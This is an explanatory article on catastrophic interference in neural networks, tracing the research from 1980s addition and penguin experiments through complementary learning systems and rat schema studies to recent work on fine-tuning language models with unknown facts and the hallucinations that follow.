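# Why late-stage training struggles to add knowledge without corrupting it

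## Training stages, stored facts and catastrophic interference

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. The model acquires most of its knowledge of the world by learning to make these predictions well. Its developers then train it further for other purposes, and they or their customers often want to add facts at this stage, such as last month's news, the contents of a company's manuals, or corrections to the model's errors.

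Adding facts late in training often works poorly. A model may recite a new fact word for word but fail to use it in reasoning, and the extra training may damage knowledge the model already had. At the end of the 1980s, psychologists found a version of this damage in very small networks, which abruptly lost earlier learning when trained on new material alone. They named it catastrophic interference, or catastrophic forgetting. It is harder to determine whether the same mechanism is at work in models with billions of connections.

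### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

Pretraining is the first and longest stage. The model starts with random parameters and learns to predict the next token in a huge mixture of web pages, books and computer code. Developers shuffle the mixture, so a recipe may appear next to a court ruling. Each document appears only once or a few times, but a well-known fact appears many times, in different wordings and contexts.

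Late-stage training here means any change to the model after the bulk of pretraining. In mid-training, developers keep the same prediction task but switch to a smaller, more selective mixture of data, often heavy in mathematics or code. Continued pretraining applies the task to a new body of text, such as medical journals. In fine-tuning, the model learns from a much smaller set of examples, typically questions paired with the answers it should give. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely.

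The stages differ roughly as follows, though individual projects vary. The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the model's weights.

| Stage | Volume | Variety | Repetition | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Trillions of tokens | Very wide | Few passes; common facts recur in many wordings | Climbs to a peak, then falls |
| Mid-training | Billions of tokens or more | Wide but selective | Favoured sources may recur | Usually falling |
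| Continued pretraining | Millions to many billions of tokens | Often one field or period | One or a few passes | Often raised again, below the peak |
| Fine-tuning | Thousands to millions of examples | Narrow | Often several passes over the same examples | Often a tenth of the peak or less |
| Reinforcement learning | Thousands to millions of prompts | Depends on the tasks | Many attempts at each prompt | Usually very low |

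Pretraining mixes examples of a fact with everything else, while fine-tuning tends to present them in a block, in a handful of wordings. The lower learning rate of the later stages limits both the harm any one step can do and how much the model learns from that step.

### Weights, gradient steps and shared storage

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly activity in one unit raises or lowers activity in the next. Training changes only the weights, so whatever the network learns must be stored in them.

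Training usually changes a network's weights through gradient steps. The network produces an output, the training program measures the error, and backpropagation works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower that error. Each weight then moves slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Kortge (1990), in *Episodic Memory in Connectionist Networks*, describes learning as movement through the space of all possible weight combinations. Half of all directions in that space would reduce the error on the current example, and a gradient step follows the steepest of them. The calculation doesn't include examples outside the current step, so it does nothing to keep the error on them from rising.

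Most networks store many facts in the same weights. A network encodes each item as a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many items. This is called a distributed representation, and its great advantage is generalisation. If Lyon and Marseille produce similar patterns, much of what the network learns about one will apply to the other without further training. The drawback is that the effects of training on different items accumulate in the same connections.

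A small example shows how learning one fact can corrupt another. A network has three inputs and one output, which is the sum of each input multiplied by its weight. Fact A switches on inputs 1 and 2 and should give 1. Fact B switches on inputs 2 and 3 and should give 0. With weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the network gets A right but gives 0.5 for B. One gradient step on B alone, with a learning rate of 0.5 and half the squared error as the loss, lowers weights 2 and 3 by 0.25 each. The network now gets B exactly right, but its output for A has fallen from 1 to 0.75 because A also uses weight 2.

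The network can store both facts. If training alternates between them, each round shrinks the remaining error to a quarter, and the weights settle at values that give the right output for both. Mixing new items with old ones is called interleaving. The interference would also vanish if B used input 3 alone, because A and B would then share no active input. More generally, Kortge states that if two input patterns are orthogonal (multiplying them unit by unit and adding the products gives zero), training on one leaves the other's output unchanged in most networks with a single layer of weights, and that careful design can make this largely true with more layers.

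### The addition experiments

Researchers in the 1980s knew that new learning disturbed old learning in connectionist networks, but they tended to treat the effect as mild. McCloskey and Cohen (1989) tested it with addition problems. *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (Hetherington and Seidenberg, 1989) describes the network they used. It had 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units, with every unit connected to all those in the next layer, for a total of 2,600 connections. Three neighbouring units stood for each digit, and digits that differed by one shared two units. The problems 1+3 and 2+3 therefore shared five of their six digit units, although they needed different answers.

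When McCloskey and Cohen drew problems at random from the whole set, the network learned them all. They then taught the sums in sequence, which seemed closer to how schools teach. The network trained on the 17 sums that contain a 1 (1+1 to 9+1, and 1+2 to 1+9) until it made no mistakes, and then only on the 17 that contain a 2. After one pass through the twos, its accuracy on the ones had dropped to 57%, and after two passes to 30%. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the first decade of work, reports that accuracy fell to 20% within the first five passes, 1% after five more, and zero by the fifteenth.

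People forget when they learn something similar, so McCloskey and Cohen also compared network forgetting with human forgetting. They used a 1959 experiment by Barnes and Underwood, in which volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives (*dax* with *regal*, for example) and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. The volunteers forgot the first list gradually, whereas a network on a similar task forgot it almost entirely. Changing the number of hidden units or the learning rate did not solve the problem.

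Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, reached the same result with networks trained to reproduce an input pattern as output. A good reproduction counted as recognising the item. He presented items one after another, as in a memory experiment with people, and tested them all afterwards. In one version with only eight items, the network had largely forgotten the early ones by the end of the list. Ratcliff also found that, while people get better at telling studied items from new ones as they study a list for longer, the networks' ability to do this either fell or fluctuated. None of the remedies he tried, including starting with a network that already held some memories, solved both problems.

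Hetherington and Seidenberg rebuilt the arithmetic network and confirmed the collapse. After one pass through the twos, the network still answered an average of 8.6 of the 16 ones problems correctly, and after five passes it answered 2.8. They then retrained it on the ones to test whether that knowledge was really gone. The network answered 12.5% of the ones correctly after a full course on the twos, 86.3% after three passes of retraining, and 97.5% after five. The retraining also included an equally hard set of new problems. The network did about as well on these as on the ones for the first five passes, but over the first 25 passes it relearned the ones faster, so the weights must have retained something about them. Failing a test is therefore poor evidence that a network's knowledge has been erased, though French's review adds that later studies found cases where the forgetting was not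 this shallow.

Hetherington and Seidenberg also phased new problems in while phasing old problems out, because children keep seeing the ones problems after they start on others. The network still solved 91% of the ones problems after 2,730 further trials that contained none of them. This suggests that strict separation into blocks causes much of the forgetting, and that a little overlap between lessons prevents most of it. Fine-tuning on new facts alone resembles the blocked schedule.

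### French's diagnosis

Blocking explains when the loss occurs, but not which memories are affected or why. French (1991), in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, argued that catastrophic forgetting is "a direct consequence of the overlap of distributed representations". To measure overlap, he compared the hidden-unit activity for two items, took the smaller of the two values at each unit, and averaged these values. For example, patterns of (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2) have an overlap of 0.3. Work on current models more often measures overlap with cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between the two patterns.

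French then reduced the overlap with a technique he called activation sharpening. Each training step slightly raised the activation of the most active hidden units and lowered that of the rest, so that each item was represented by fewer units. The test network had eight hidden units. It learned eleven associations, then one new one, after which French tested it on an old one. The standard network almost always failed badly and took 330 training cycles on average to relearn the old association. The average fell to 81 cycles with one sharpened unit and 53 with two, but rose to 175 with three, and sharpening four units gave no benefit. Overlap in the hidden layer changed in broadly the same way. Because French changed the representations deliberately and forgetting changed with them, this is better evidence than a correlation that overlap causes forgetting, although it comes from a tiny network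 and a single kind of task.

Kortge's simulations gave similar results. When networks learned 15 random patterns in sequence, larger networks forgot less. But when the patterns were all variants of one prototype, a larger network forgot at least as much as a small one. A different learning rule did help, by changing mainly the weights leading from the unfamiliar parts of each input. So the forgetting comes partly from how ordinary gradient steps distribute changes across the weights, not wholly from the architecture.

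Overlap is a weaker explanation for why the drop is so steep. French's review suggests that the space of weights contains "cliffs", where a small change to the weights ruins earlier learning. Its evidence is indirect and comes from experiments in which tiny changes to a network's starting weights greatly altered how long the network took to learn.

### The stability–plasticity trade-off

Storing every fact in a separate row of a table would prevent interference, because adding a row leaves the others unchanged, but a table cannot generalise to inputs that nobody entered. A fully distributed network generalises well but is easily disrupted, and French held that some trade-off between generalisation and resistance to interference was unavoidable. This is a form of the broader stability–plasticity trade-off. A learning system must be plastic enough to take in new information and stable enough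 to keep what it has, and changes that favour one tend to weaken the other. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, proposed that the brain manages this by dividing the work between a fast memory system and a slow one.

The early exception to catastrophic interference that is most interesting for language models involves networks that had already been trained. McRae and Hetherington (1993) first trained a network on a random sample from a highly regular domain and found that later items from that domain no longer caused catastrophic interference. French's review offers the intuitive explanation that once a network has captured the regularities, a new example resembles the old ones and requires little change. Prior learning alone cannot be enough, however, because Ratcliff's network had prior memories and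 still suffered catastrophic interference.

A pretrained language model has already learned many of the regularities of language, so one would expect it to absorb new material easily when that material follows familiar patterns. But people most often want to add arbitrary facts, such as the name of a town's new mayor, which follow no pattern. Catastrophic interference also remains a concern even though networks have grown much larger. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), a review of the problem in modern deep networks, still describes them as almost completely lacking the human ability to learn one thing after another.

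### Four ways to corrupt knowledge

The claim that late-stage training corrupts a model's knowledge can mean different things. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on a few hundred sentences about an invented town, Velmora, whose mayor is Ida Kronholt.

The most obvious failure is *forgetting*, in which the model answered a question correctly before the update and answers it wrongly afterwards. For example, it used to name Canberra as the capital of Australia and now names Sydney. In *spillover*, the new material appears where it is irrelevant, as when a user asks who composed *Carmen* and the model replies "Ida Kronholt", a name from the new material. If the model used to answer "Bizet", the reply is also a case of forgetting, but the name shows where the wrong answer came from.

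*Isolation* leaves old knowledge intact but limits how the model can use the new fact. The model correctly completes "The mayor of Velmora is" with "Ida Kronholt", but it cannot say which town she governs or combine the fact with another to draw a conclusion. *Guessing* changes how the model responds to questions it cannot answer. Before fine-tuning, when asked for the mayor of an obscure village, it replied that it did not know. After fine-tuning, it confidently gives a name.

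These four failures may have different causes, so an explanation that works for one may be wrong for another. Shared weights readily explain forgetting and spillover. Isolation may have more to do with the few wordings in which the new fact appeared. Guessing need not involve any loss of knowledge, since a model trained only on questions that have answers may learn always to give one. Even when a model seems to have forgotten an answer, its weights may still encode it, as the quick recovery of the addition facts showed. Each of the nine cases ahead, from a toy network taught about a penguin to the alignment training of current models, bears on one or more of the four failures.

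## A small network learns about a penguin

The networks in the early interference experiments mostly learned lists of sums, word pairs or random patterns. A language model's knowledge is more organised. Once a model has learned that a wren is a bird, it can work out that a wren has feathers. In 1995 McClelland and colleagues tested what happens to organised knowledge of this kind when a network learns a new fact that fits it badly. Their simulation became the central argument for complementary learning systems theory, which holds that a slow learner of shared structure (the neocortex) needs a separate fast store of single episodes (the hippocampus). Experiments on rats later forced a revision, and the revised theory makes more precise predictions about language models than the original.

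### Eight living things and four relations

The psychologist David Rumelhart devised the network in 1990. It takes a living thing and a relation as input and should switch on every correct completion. The living things are two trees (pine and oak), two flowers (rose and daisy), two birds (robin and canary) and two fish (salmon and sunfish). The relations are *isa*, *is*, *can* and *has*. Given *canary* and *can*, for example, the network should switch on *grow*, *move*, *fly* and *sing*. Eight living things and four relations make 32 training items. The 1995 version also had inputs for broader terms such as *bird* and *plant*.

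Each thing has its own input unit, which connects to a layer of eight representation units. These and the four relation units feed 15 hidden units, which feed 36 output units, one for each possible answer. The connections from a thing's input unit to the representation layer are used only for that thing, while all the things share the later connections.

The weights start at random values, so the representations follow no pattern at first. Training presents the items in mixed order, with a small gradient step after each. After 25 passes through the training set, the representation of *oak* was still closer to *canary* than to *pine*. By 200 passes the network had separated plants from animals but still confused the kinds of plant, and by 500 it had the whole hierarchy, with trees, flowers, birds and fish each forming a pair. Nobody had supplied this hierarchy, and the input units for *robin*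 and *canary* have nothing in common, so the similarity between the two birds comes entirely from the answers they share.

Shared representations let the network answer questions it wasn't trained on. When McClelland and colleagues added a sparrow, they taught the network only what kind of thing a sparrow is (the *isa* relation), mixed in with the old items. The network gave the sparrow a representation close to those of the known birds and answered correctly about its other properties wherever those birds agreed. Where the known birds differed, its answer fell in between. Developers want late-stage training to generalize in the same way, so that a model can use a new fact to answer questions other than the one it practised.

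### Teaching the penguin

A penguin is a bird, but it swims and doesn't fly. McClelland and colleagues taught the trained network these facts in two ways, using the same learning rate. In focused learning, they presented only the penguin facts, up to 100 times. In interleaved learning, they added the penguin facts to the full training set and continued training as before.

Focused learning was quicker, but it damaged what the network already knew. As the network learned that the penguin swims and can't fly, it began to respond as if the same were true of all animals and, to a lesser extent, all plants. Performance fell most on the robin and the canary, mainly on the outputs where they differ from the penguin. It improved slightly on the fish, since a penguin can do everything a fish can. This is both forgetting (the network loses the fact that the robin flies) and spillover (it attributes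 swimming to things that don't swim), two of the four failures. The damage was milder than in McCloskey and Cohen's networks, but far greater than under interleaving.

Interleaved learning took much longer, partly because each pass also covered everything else and partly because the network learned less from each presentation of the penguin. But it eventually learned the penguin with barely any harm to its knowledge of the other animals. The longer training let it shift the neighbouring representations slightly and form a separate one for a swimming bird.

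McClelland and colleagues gave two reasons why a network that stores shared structure has to learn slowly. The first is that smaller steps average over more examples. Suppose a weight tracks how often two features occur together by moving a fraction ε of the way towards each new observation. If ε is 1, the weight reflects only the latest example, whereas an ε of 0.01 averages over roughly the last hundred and gives a much better estimate of how often the features usually occur together. The second reason is that the best change to one weight depends on the values of all the others, so a gradient step is only sure to help if it is tiny, and larger steps can undo one another.

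### Amnesia and the two memory systems

A brain that learned only in this way would need many repetitions to remember what happened at breakfast. People need only one, and evidence that they use a separate system for this comes from amnesia. In 1957 Scoville and Milner described a patient, HM, after surgeons had removed large parts of his hippocampus and the surrounding tissue on both sides of the brain. HM kept his intellect and older memories, but he had severe difficulty remembering what happened after the operation or in the weeks and months before it.

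Such patients have trouble with only some kinds of learning. They struggle to learn arbitrary word pairs, but they acquire skills such as tracing a figure seen in a mirror, and they can tell as well as anyone whether a new item belongs to a category they have studied. They can also learn facts through heavy repetition, but often can use them only in the setting where they learned them.

Their memory loss also depends on how old the memory is. They lose recent memories and keep very old ones, with a gradient in between that can span 15 years or more. Something about a memory must change while the hippocampus is still intact, because in animals an older memory can survive hippocampal damage better than a newer one. In two experiments on rats, damage within a day of an experience left performance at chance, while later damage did much less harm. This could not happen if the brain stored every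 memory twice from the start, with no transfer between systems, and the hippocampal copy simply faded sooner.

In McClelland and colleagues' account, the neocortex stores knowledge in the same connections it uses for everyday processing, and each experience changes these only slightly. The hippocampus stores a compressed version of the neocortical pattern through large, rapid changes. It uses sparse patterns, in which few neurons fire at once, so the patterns for even similar situations overlap little. Later, a fragment of the experience can bring back the whole hippocampal pattern, and return pathways then recreate the original activity in the neocortex. Each time this happens, the neocortex gets one more small training step. Other experiences and memories come between these steps, so the learning is interleaved.

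Some of this reinstatement seems to happen during rest. Wilson and McNaughton recorded 50 to 100 hippocampal neurons at a time in rats exploring an enclosure. The pattern of which neurons fired together came back when the rats later rested or slept elsewhere, but was absent from their sleep before the exploration. This is good evidence of replay inside the hippocampus, but McClelland and colleagues acknowledged in 1995 that there was little direct evidence that it reached the neocortex.

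The theory also explains why arbitrary details are the hardest part of a memory to make permanent. Most facts are only partly arbitrary. Someone who hears of President Kennedy's assassination already knows about presidents, motorcades and rifles, so much of the story fits existing connections in the neocortex. The date and time don't follow from anything the person already knows, so they need more repetitions, and they are lost if the hippocampal trace fades before the neocortex has learned them.

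### Rats that learned in one trial

According to the 1995 theory, new material should enter the neocortex slowly. In *Schemas and memory consolidation* (2007), Tse, Langston and colleagues found a case where it enters within two days.

They trained rats in an arena 1.6 metres square with distinctive landmarks. Six places each hid food of a different flavour. In each trial, a rat tasted one flavour in a start box and then had to find the place that held more of it. Each session had one trial per flavour, and the rats took several weeks to learn the six flavour–place pairs. The experimenters then replaced two of the pairs with new ones, using new flavours at nearby places, and gave the rats a single trial on each. The next day the rats searched in the right places.

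Two days after that single trial, the experimenters destroyed the hippocampus in some of the rats and performed sham surgery on the others. After recovery, the two groups remembered both the new pairs and the old ones, so by then the memories must have existed outside the hippocampus. Rats whose hippocampus was destroyed only three hours after the trial forgot the new pairs. Rats that had spent weeks in a second arena, where the flavours kept changing places, did not learn new pairs there from one trial. The rats therefore needed more than familiarity with an arena. They needed a schema, which is what psychologists call an organised body of knowledge in which each item has a definite place.

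McClelland (2013) points out in *Incorporating Rapid Neocortical Learning of New Schema-Consistent Information* that the experiment was limited because the new places lay right beside old ones. The rats may only have attached new flavours to places they already knew, which is perhaps the easiest thing to learn. They also still needed the hippocampus at the start, since rats without one could not learn any further pairs, even in the familiar arena. McClelland suggests that the hippocampus may replay the new experience several times shortly afterwards, but he leaves its exact role open.

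### Why a trout is easier than a penguin

McClelland noticed that in 1995 he and his colleagues had tested only a fact that conflicted with the network's knowledge, the penguin, and had hardly considered whether the conflict mattered. He returned to Rumelhart's network and compared the penguin with two new animals that fit that knowledge, a trout with the properties of the known fish and a cardinal with those of a known bird. He trained the network on each animal alone, using one *isa* item and one *can* item.

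The network learned the trout and the cardinal much faster than the penguin, and the other animals hardly suffered. Nothing had changed in the learning rate or any other setting. The difference comes from how the error travels back through the network:

1. At first the trout's input unit has random connections to the representation layer, so the network gives wrong answers about it.
2. Backpropagation carries the error back through the shared connections. These already turn a fish-like representation into fish answers, so the error signal pushes the trout's own connections towards a fish-like representation.
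3. The *isa* item and the *can* item push the same way, and the changes add up quickly. For the penguin, *isa* pulls towards the birds and *can* towards the fish, so the two partly cancel.
4. Once the trout has a fish-like representation, most of its error has gone and the shared connections have little left to correct. The penguin gets stuck between birds and fish, where the network half activates both *fly* and *swim*. Only the shared connections can remove the remaining error, and changing them alters the answers for every other animal.

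McClelland checked the third step by measuring how much of the weight change survived. He took the net change in the connections to the representation layer after five passes and divided it by the sum of the changes made along the way. A weight that moves up by 0.1 and then back down by 0.1 scores zero. The ratio was 0.93 when the new item fitted the schema, and 0.27 for three nonsense creatures that mixed the properties of plants and animals, such as a plant that is also a fish and can sing. Over the same five passes, the average error on the critical outputs fell from 0.81 to 0.47 for the consistent animals, but only from about 0.86 to 0.83 for the nonsense ones.

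To check the fourth step, he froze every connection except those from the new animal's own input unit. After 20 passes, every output for the trout was closer to the right value than to the wrong one. The network couldn't do this for the penguin or the nonsense creatures even after 100 passes. Changing the trout's own connections is enough to place it among the fish, but no setting of the penguin's own connections produces the right outputs for a bird that swims.

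The rats showed a similar pattern. In 2011 Tse, Takeuchi and colleagues, in *Schema-dependent gene activation and memory encoding in neocortex*, found that learning new pairs strongly activated genes associated with changes at synapses, in part of the prefrontal cortex. Two new pairs in a familiar arena produced much more of this activity than six new pairs in an unfamiliar one. In McClelland's network, one new consistent animal changed the connections to the representation layer far more than three nonsense creatures did. The match is imperfect because the nonsense creatures still considerably changed the shared connections near the output, where change does harm. McClelland counts this as a shortcoming of the network as a model of the brain.

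He concluded that it is misleading to call neocortical learning slow, and proposed "prior-knowledge dependent" instead. Building a new schema or learning something that conflicts with an existing one takes a long time, but learning something that fits an existing one can be fast.

### Splitting a new fact into a familiar part and a new part

Most new facts are neither trouts nor penguins, since they are partly predictable and partly not. McClelland, McNaughton and Lampinen (2020), in *Integration of new information in memory*, gave a mathematical account of how a network handles the two parts. It starts from a table with a row for each item and a column for each property. Here is a small one:

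| | Wings | Feathers | Small | Large | Meek | Fierce | Bark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hawk | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Oak | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Singular value decomposition rewrites a table like this as a sum of simpler tables, called dimensions. Each dimension has a list *u* with one number per item, a list *v* with one number per property, and a strength *s*. Each cell in a dimension is its item's number times its property's number times *s*. The first dimension accounts for as much of the variation in the table as any single dimension can, the next for as much as possible of what remains, and so on.

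The strongest dimension here (*s* = 2.45) describes the average bird. It gives the sparrow and the hawk 1 for wings and feathers, and 0.5 for small, large, meek and fierce. The next (*s* = 1.41) separates the two birds. For the sparrow, it adds 0.5 to small and meek and subtracts 0.5 from large and fierce, and it does the reverse for the hawk. The last (*s* = 1) gives the oak its bark. Together, the three dimensions reproduce the table exactly.

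The decomposition also predicts how a simple kind of network learns. In a deep linear network, each unit just adds up its weighted inputs, and there is at least one layer between input and output. Saxe and others had shown that such a network, trained on all the items together from small random weights, learns each dimension along its own S-shaped curve. If *a*(*t*) is the strength the network has reached after *t* passes, then

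*a*(*t*) = *s* · e^(2*st*/τ) / (e^(2*st*/τ) + *s*/*a*(0) − 1)

where τ is a constant that depends on the learning rate. The curve starts at *a*(0) and levels off at *s*. Strong dimensions therefore come first, which explains why Rumelhart's network separated plants from animals long before it could tell a pine from an oak. The starting value matters as well. If the network already has most of a dimension, little time is needed for the rest.

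The network next has to learn about a sparrowhawk, which has wings and feathers and is both small and fierce. Before training on it, the network outputs zero for every property, so its squared error is 4, one for each property the sparrowhawk has. The average bird matches the sparrowhawk on wings and feathers and has a value of 0.5 for each of the other four properties. Once the network gives the sparrowhawk the same outputs as the average bird, the error drops to 4 × 0.5² = 1. This requires changing only the sparrowhawk's own input connections, so it is quick and doesn't damage what the network already knows.

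Training can't remove the remaining error the same way, because the old dimensions can make a bird small and meek or large and fierce, but not small and fierce. If training continues on the sparrowhawk alone, it changes the shared connections to add 0.5 to the sparrowhawk's outputs for small and fierce and subtract 0.5 from its outputs for large and meek. The sparrowhawk's hidden pattern is the average of the two old birds' patterns, and each of those consists of this average plus a part at right angles to it. The whole correction therefore carries over to both. The sparrow's output for meek falls from 1 to 0.5, and its output for fierce rises from 0 to 0.5. The error on the sparrowhawk falls from 1 to 0, but the errors on the sparrow and the hawk each rise from 0 to 1. The oak has no part in these dimensions, so its output for bark doesn't change.

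With interleaving, the network can learn a new dimension that accommodates all three birds. Recomputing the decomposition with the sparrowhawk in the table gives this dimension a strength of 0.80 and raises the strength of the average-bird dimension from 2.45 to 3.06. The network has already learned most of the average-bird dimension, which by the equation reaches 99% of its new strength after about 0.5τ. Starting from a strength of 0.001, the new dimension takes about 7τ to reach 99% of its full strength, some 13 times as long.

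McClelland, McNaughton and Lampinen found the same pattern with a larger table of eight plants and animals. The new item, a sparrowhawk, had nine properties, including one unique to it. Prior knowledge helped with the predictable part, so the error fell from 9 to about 2.5 almost at once, and when they froze the output connections during this phase, knowledge of the old items was unharmed. Focused training then removed the rest of the error, but it severely damaged knowledge of the other birds and did less damage to the fish and none to the plants. With interleaving, the damage to the other birds was small and temporary, but prior knowledge didn't help with the new dimension, which took as long to learn as if the network had been learning everything from scratch.

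### Replaying only what is similar

A person could not review everything they know each time they learn a fact, and repeating all of pretraining for every update to a language model would be nearly as impractical. The mathematics suggests replaying old items in proportion to how much the new one disrupts them. If learning about a new bird damages the network's knowledge of birds a lot, of fish a little and of plants not at all, then training can replay mostly birds, a few fish and no plants.

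In 2020 McClelland and colleagues tested this under the name similarity-weighted interleaved learning. Each pass presented the sparrowhawk once, each of the two known birds once, each of the two fish 0.2 times (by scaling down the learning rate) and the plants not at all. That makes 3.4 presentations per pass, against 9 for full interleaving, and the network learned the sparrowhawk in the same number of passes with virtually the same results. A control condition also used 3.4 presentations but replayed every old item equally, at 0.3 times each. Learning was slower by almost exactly the amount expected from how much less often the birds appeared, so its speed depended on how often the network was trained on the related items.

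McClelland and colleagues report that similarity weighting gave no comparable advantage with some other datasets and network designs. The penguin example has a clean hierarchy in which plants and animals share no properties. Similarity weighting should help most when each item overlaps with only a few others. If everything overlaps a little with everything else, there is no small set of neighbours to replay.

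### Four predictions for language models

If late-stage training of a language model works like focused learning in these networks, four things should follow. The example is again the developer who fine-tunes a model on sentences about Velmora and its mayor, Ida Kronholt.

1. **Damage falls on related facts.** The model should make more new mistakes about other towns and their mayors than about chemistry. More exactly, if one measures before the update how much each old fact's representation overlaps with that of the new fact, the facts with the most overlap should break most often, especially where the right answers differ. Damage spread evenly over all subjects would count against the theory.

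2. **Consistent facts are cheap to add.** The model should quickly learn that Velmora is a town with a council and streets, since this only requires it to treat Velmora like other towns. A claim that crosses categories, for instance that Velmora is a town whose mayor is a river, should take more training and do more harm. "Consistent" here refers to fitting the structure of what the model has learned. A fact can fit perfectly well and still be false.

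3. **Mixing in old material protects it.** Adding general text to the fine-tuning data should reduce forgetting, and adding text about other towns should reduce it more for the same number of tokens. The new fact should also take longer to learn, because some of the old material pushes the weights the other way. If mixing only diluted the new data, random text would protect as well as related text.

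4. **Arbitrary facts need a separate fast store.** Nothing about Velmora makes "Ida Kronholt" more likely than any other name. The model should therefore struggle to learn the name both quickly and harmlessly in its ordinary weights, and should do better if something else holds it in the meantime.

The fourth prediction needs more care than the others because Rumelhart's network learned about the penguin without anything like a hippocampus, given enough interleaved practice. McClelland and colleagues said in 1995 that such networks can learn wholly arbitrary pairs the same way. A network needs a fast store only when it must be able to use a fact at once, after few presentations, and without damaging its other knowledge. News and corrections usually have to be learned under these conditions, which is why several groups have built fast stores for language models.

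### Where the analogy is weak

A language model's size may not be enough to protect what it has already learned. It has billions of connections, while Rumelhart's network has about 800, and the extra connections might let it learn about the penguin without changing what it has learned about the robin. But extra units did not help Kortge's networks when the patterns were variants of one prototype, and facts about mayors look more like such variants than like random patterns.

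Another difference is that the equation describes a linear network with two layers of weights, while a language model has dozens of layers and is far from linear. McClelland and colleagues cite work in which linear networks behaved much the same regardless of depth, and the equation's predictions agree with the behavior of Rumelhart's nonlinear network. The researchers still advise caution about applying the results to deeper nonlinear networks. Also, nobody can compute the singular values of everything a language model knows.

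A more serious problem is that the trout was harmless largely because it had its own input unit, so the network could change the trout's connections without changing any other item's. McClelland regards such separate units as unrealistic, and says that with shared input units the same result would require new inputs that overlap very little with old ones. A language model has no separate unit for Velmora. It processes the name as a few tokens that also occur in other words, within a sentence of common words, using weights that also process all other text. Even a perfectly consistent fact may therefore do more damage in a language model than the trout did in the small network.

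A language model has no hippocampus, but it can also learn without changing its weights, by using information in its input, such as a document that a user has pasted in. Researchers call this in-context learning, as opposed to in-weight learning. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* (2024) compares the two in networks that had to sort items into categories. Networks that learned only through their weights forgot earlier categories when the examples came in blocks but not when they were interleaved, as expected from the older work. Without earlier training on related tasks, the networks couldn't make any use of the 32 examples in their input, so a network must first acquire the ability to learn in context.

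Like the hippocampus, a language model's context can hold an arbitrary fact after one presentation without changing the old knowledge. But the fact lasts only as long as the text stays in the input, and a standard language model doesn't replay that text into its weights afterwards. Anyone who wants the model to keep the fact has to supply the replay as training data and choose what to mix with it.

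## Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

If fine-tuning a language model is like teaching a small network about the penguin, new facts should damage old ones, mostly the old ones that resemble them. This is harder to test than it was with eight plants and animals, because nobody has a list of everything a language model knows. Researchers must first find out which facts are new to it. Fine-tuning also teaches the model how to answer, for example in two words instead of a paragraph, so a change in accuracy could come from the new style of answer instead of the new facts.

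### Sorting facts into known and unknown

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, devised a sorting method that later studies adopted. They took questions about people, places and works from a public collection, EntityQuestions, and put them to PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, before any fine-tuning. Each question went in ten times, each time after a different set of four worked examples. Each time, the researchers recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. The results put each question in one of four categories:

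| Category | The model's answers | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Most probable answer always right | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Most probable answer sometimes right | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Most probable answer never right, but some sampled answers are | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
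| Unknown | No answer right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

They then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size that contained different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on separate test questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown. Up to then the unknown facts did no harm, and removing them made almost no difference. After 50 passes the model had learned everything in the training set, and the more unknown facts the set contained, the worse the model did on the test. A simple formula fits the results well:

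accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × *K* − 8.3 × *U*

*K* and *U* are the known and unknown examples the model has learned so far, each as a fraction of the whole training set. For a set split evenly between the two and fully learned, the formula predicts 36.4% accuracy, and the measured accuracy was 38.8%. Accuracy is low throughout because the test includes many facts the model never knew. The damage was clearest in the model trained only on unknown facts, which answered 95.6% of HighlyKnown test questions correctly at its early peak but only 55.8% after 50 passes.

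Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model was learning to give answers with no basis in what it knew. One reason is that the damage spread to kinds of question absent from training. Training on the locations of unfamiliar places made the model worse at answering questions about who founded things. Another reason is that the damage disappeared when they changed the answers to the unknown training questions to "I don't know". The model was then right on 61.8% of the questions it answered, both at the early peak and after 50 passes. But relabelling removes the new facts as well as the encouragement to guess, so it would also have helped if the new facts were doing the damage by interfering with old ones.

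### Eight thousand known facts and eight thousand unknown ones

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, redesigned the experiment to measure forgetting directly. They kept only the two extreme categories and trained on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts of four kinds, such as which country a place is in. They tested forgetting on other HighlyKnown facts held out of training. Most experiments used Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters.

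In the first pass or two, the model learned the question format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. Accuracy fell by about 15 points to 78% as the model learned the unknown facts, then levelled off. In a control run without the unknown facts, held-out accuracy ended at 96%, so the loss comes from learning new facts, not from fine-tuning itself. However, accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts dropped from about 16% to 5% in the control run, perhaps because practice on easy questions makes weakly held knowledge harder to retrieve.

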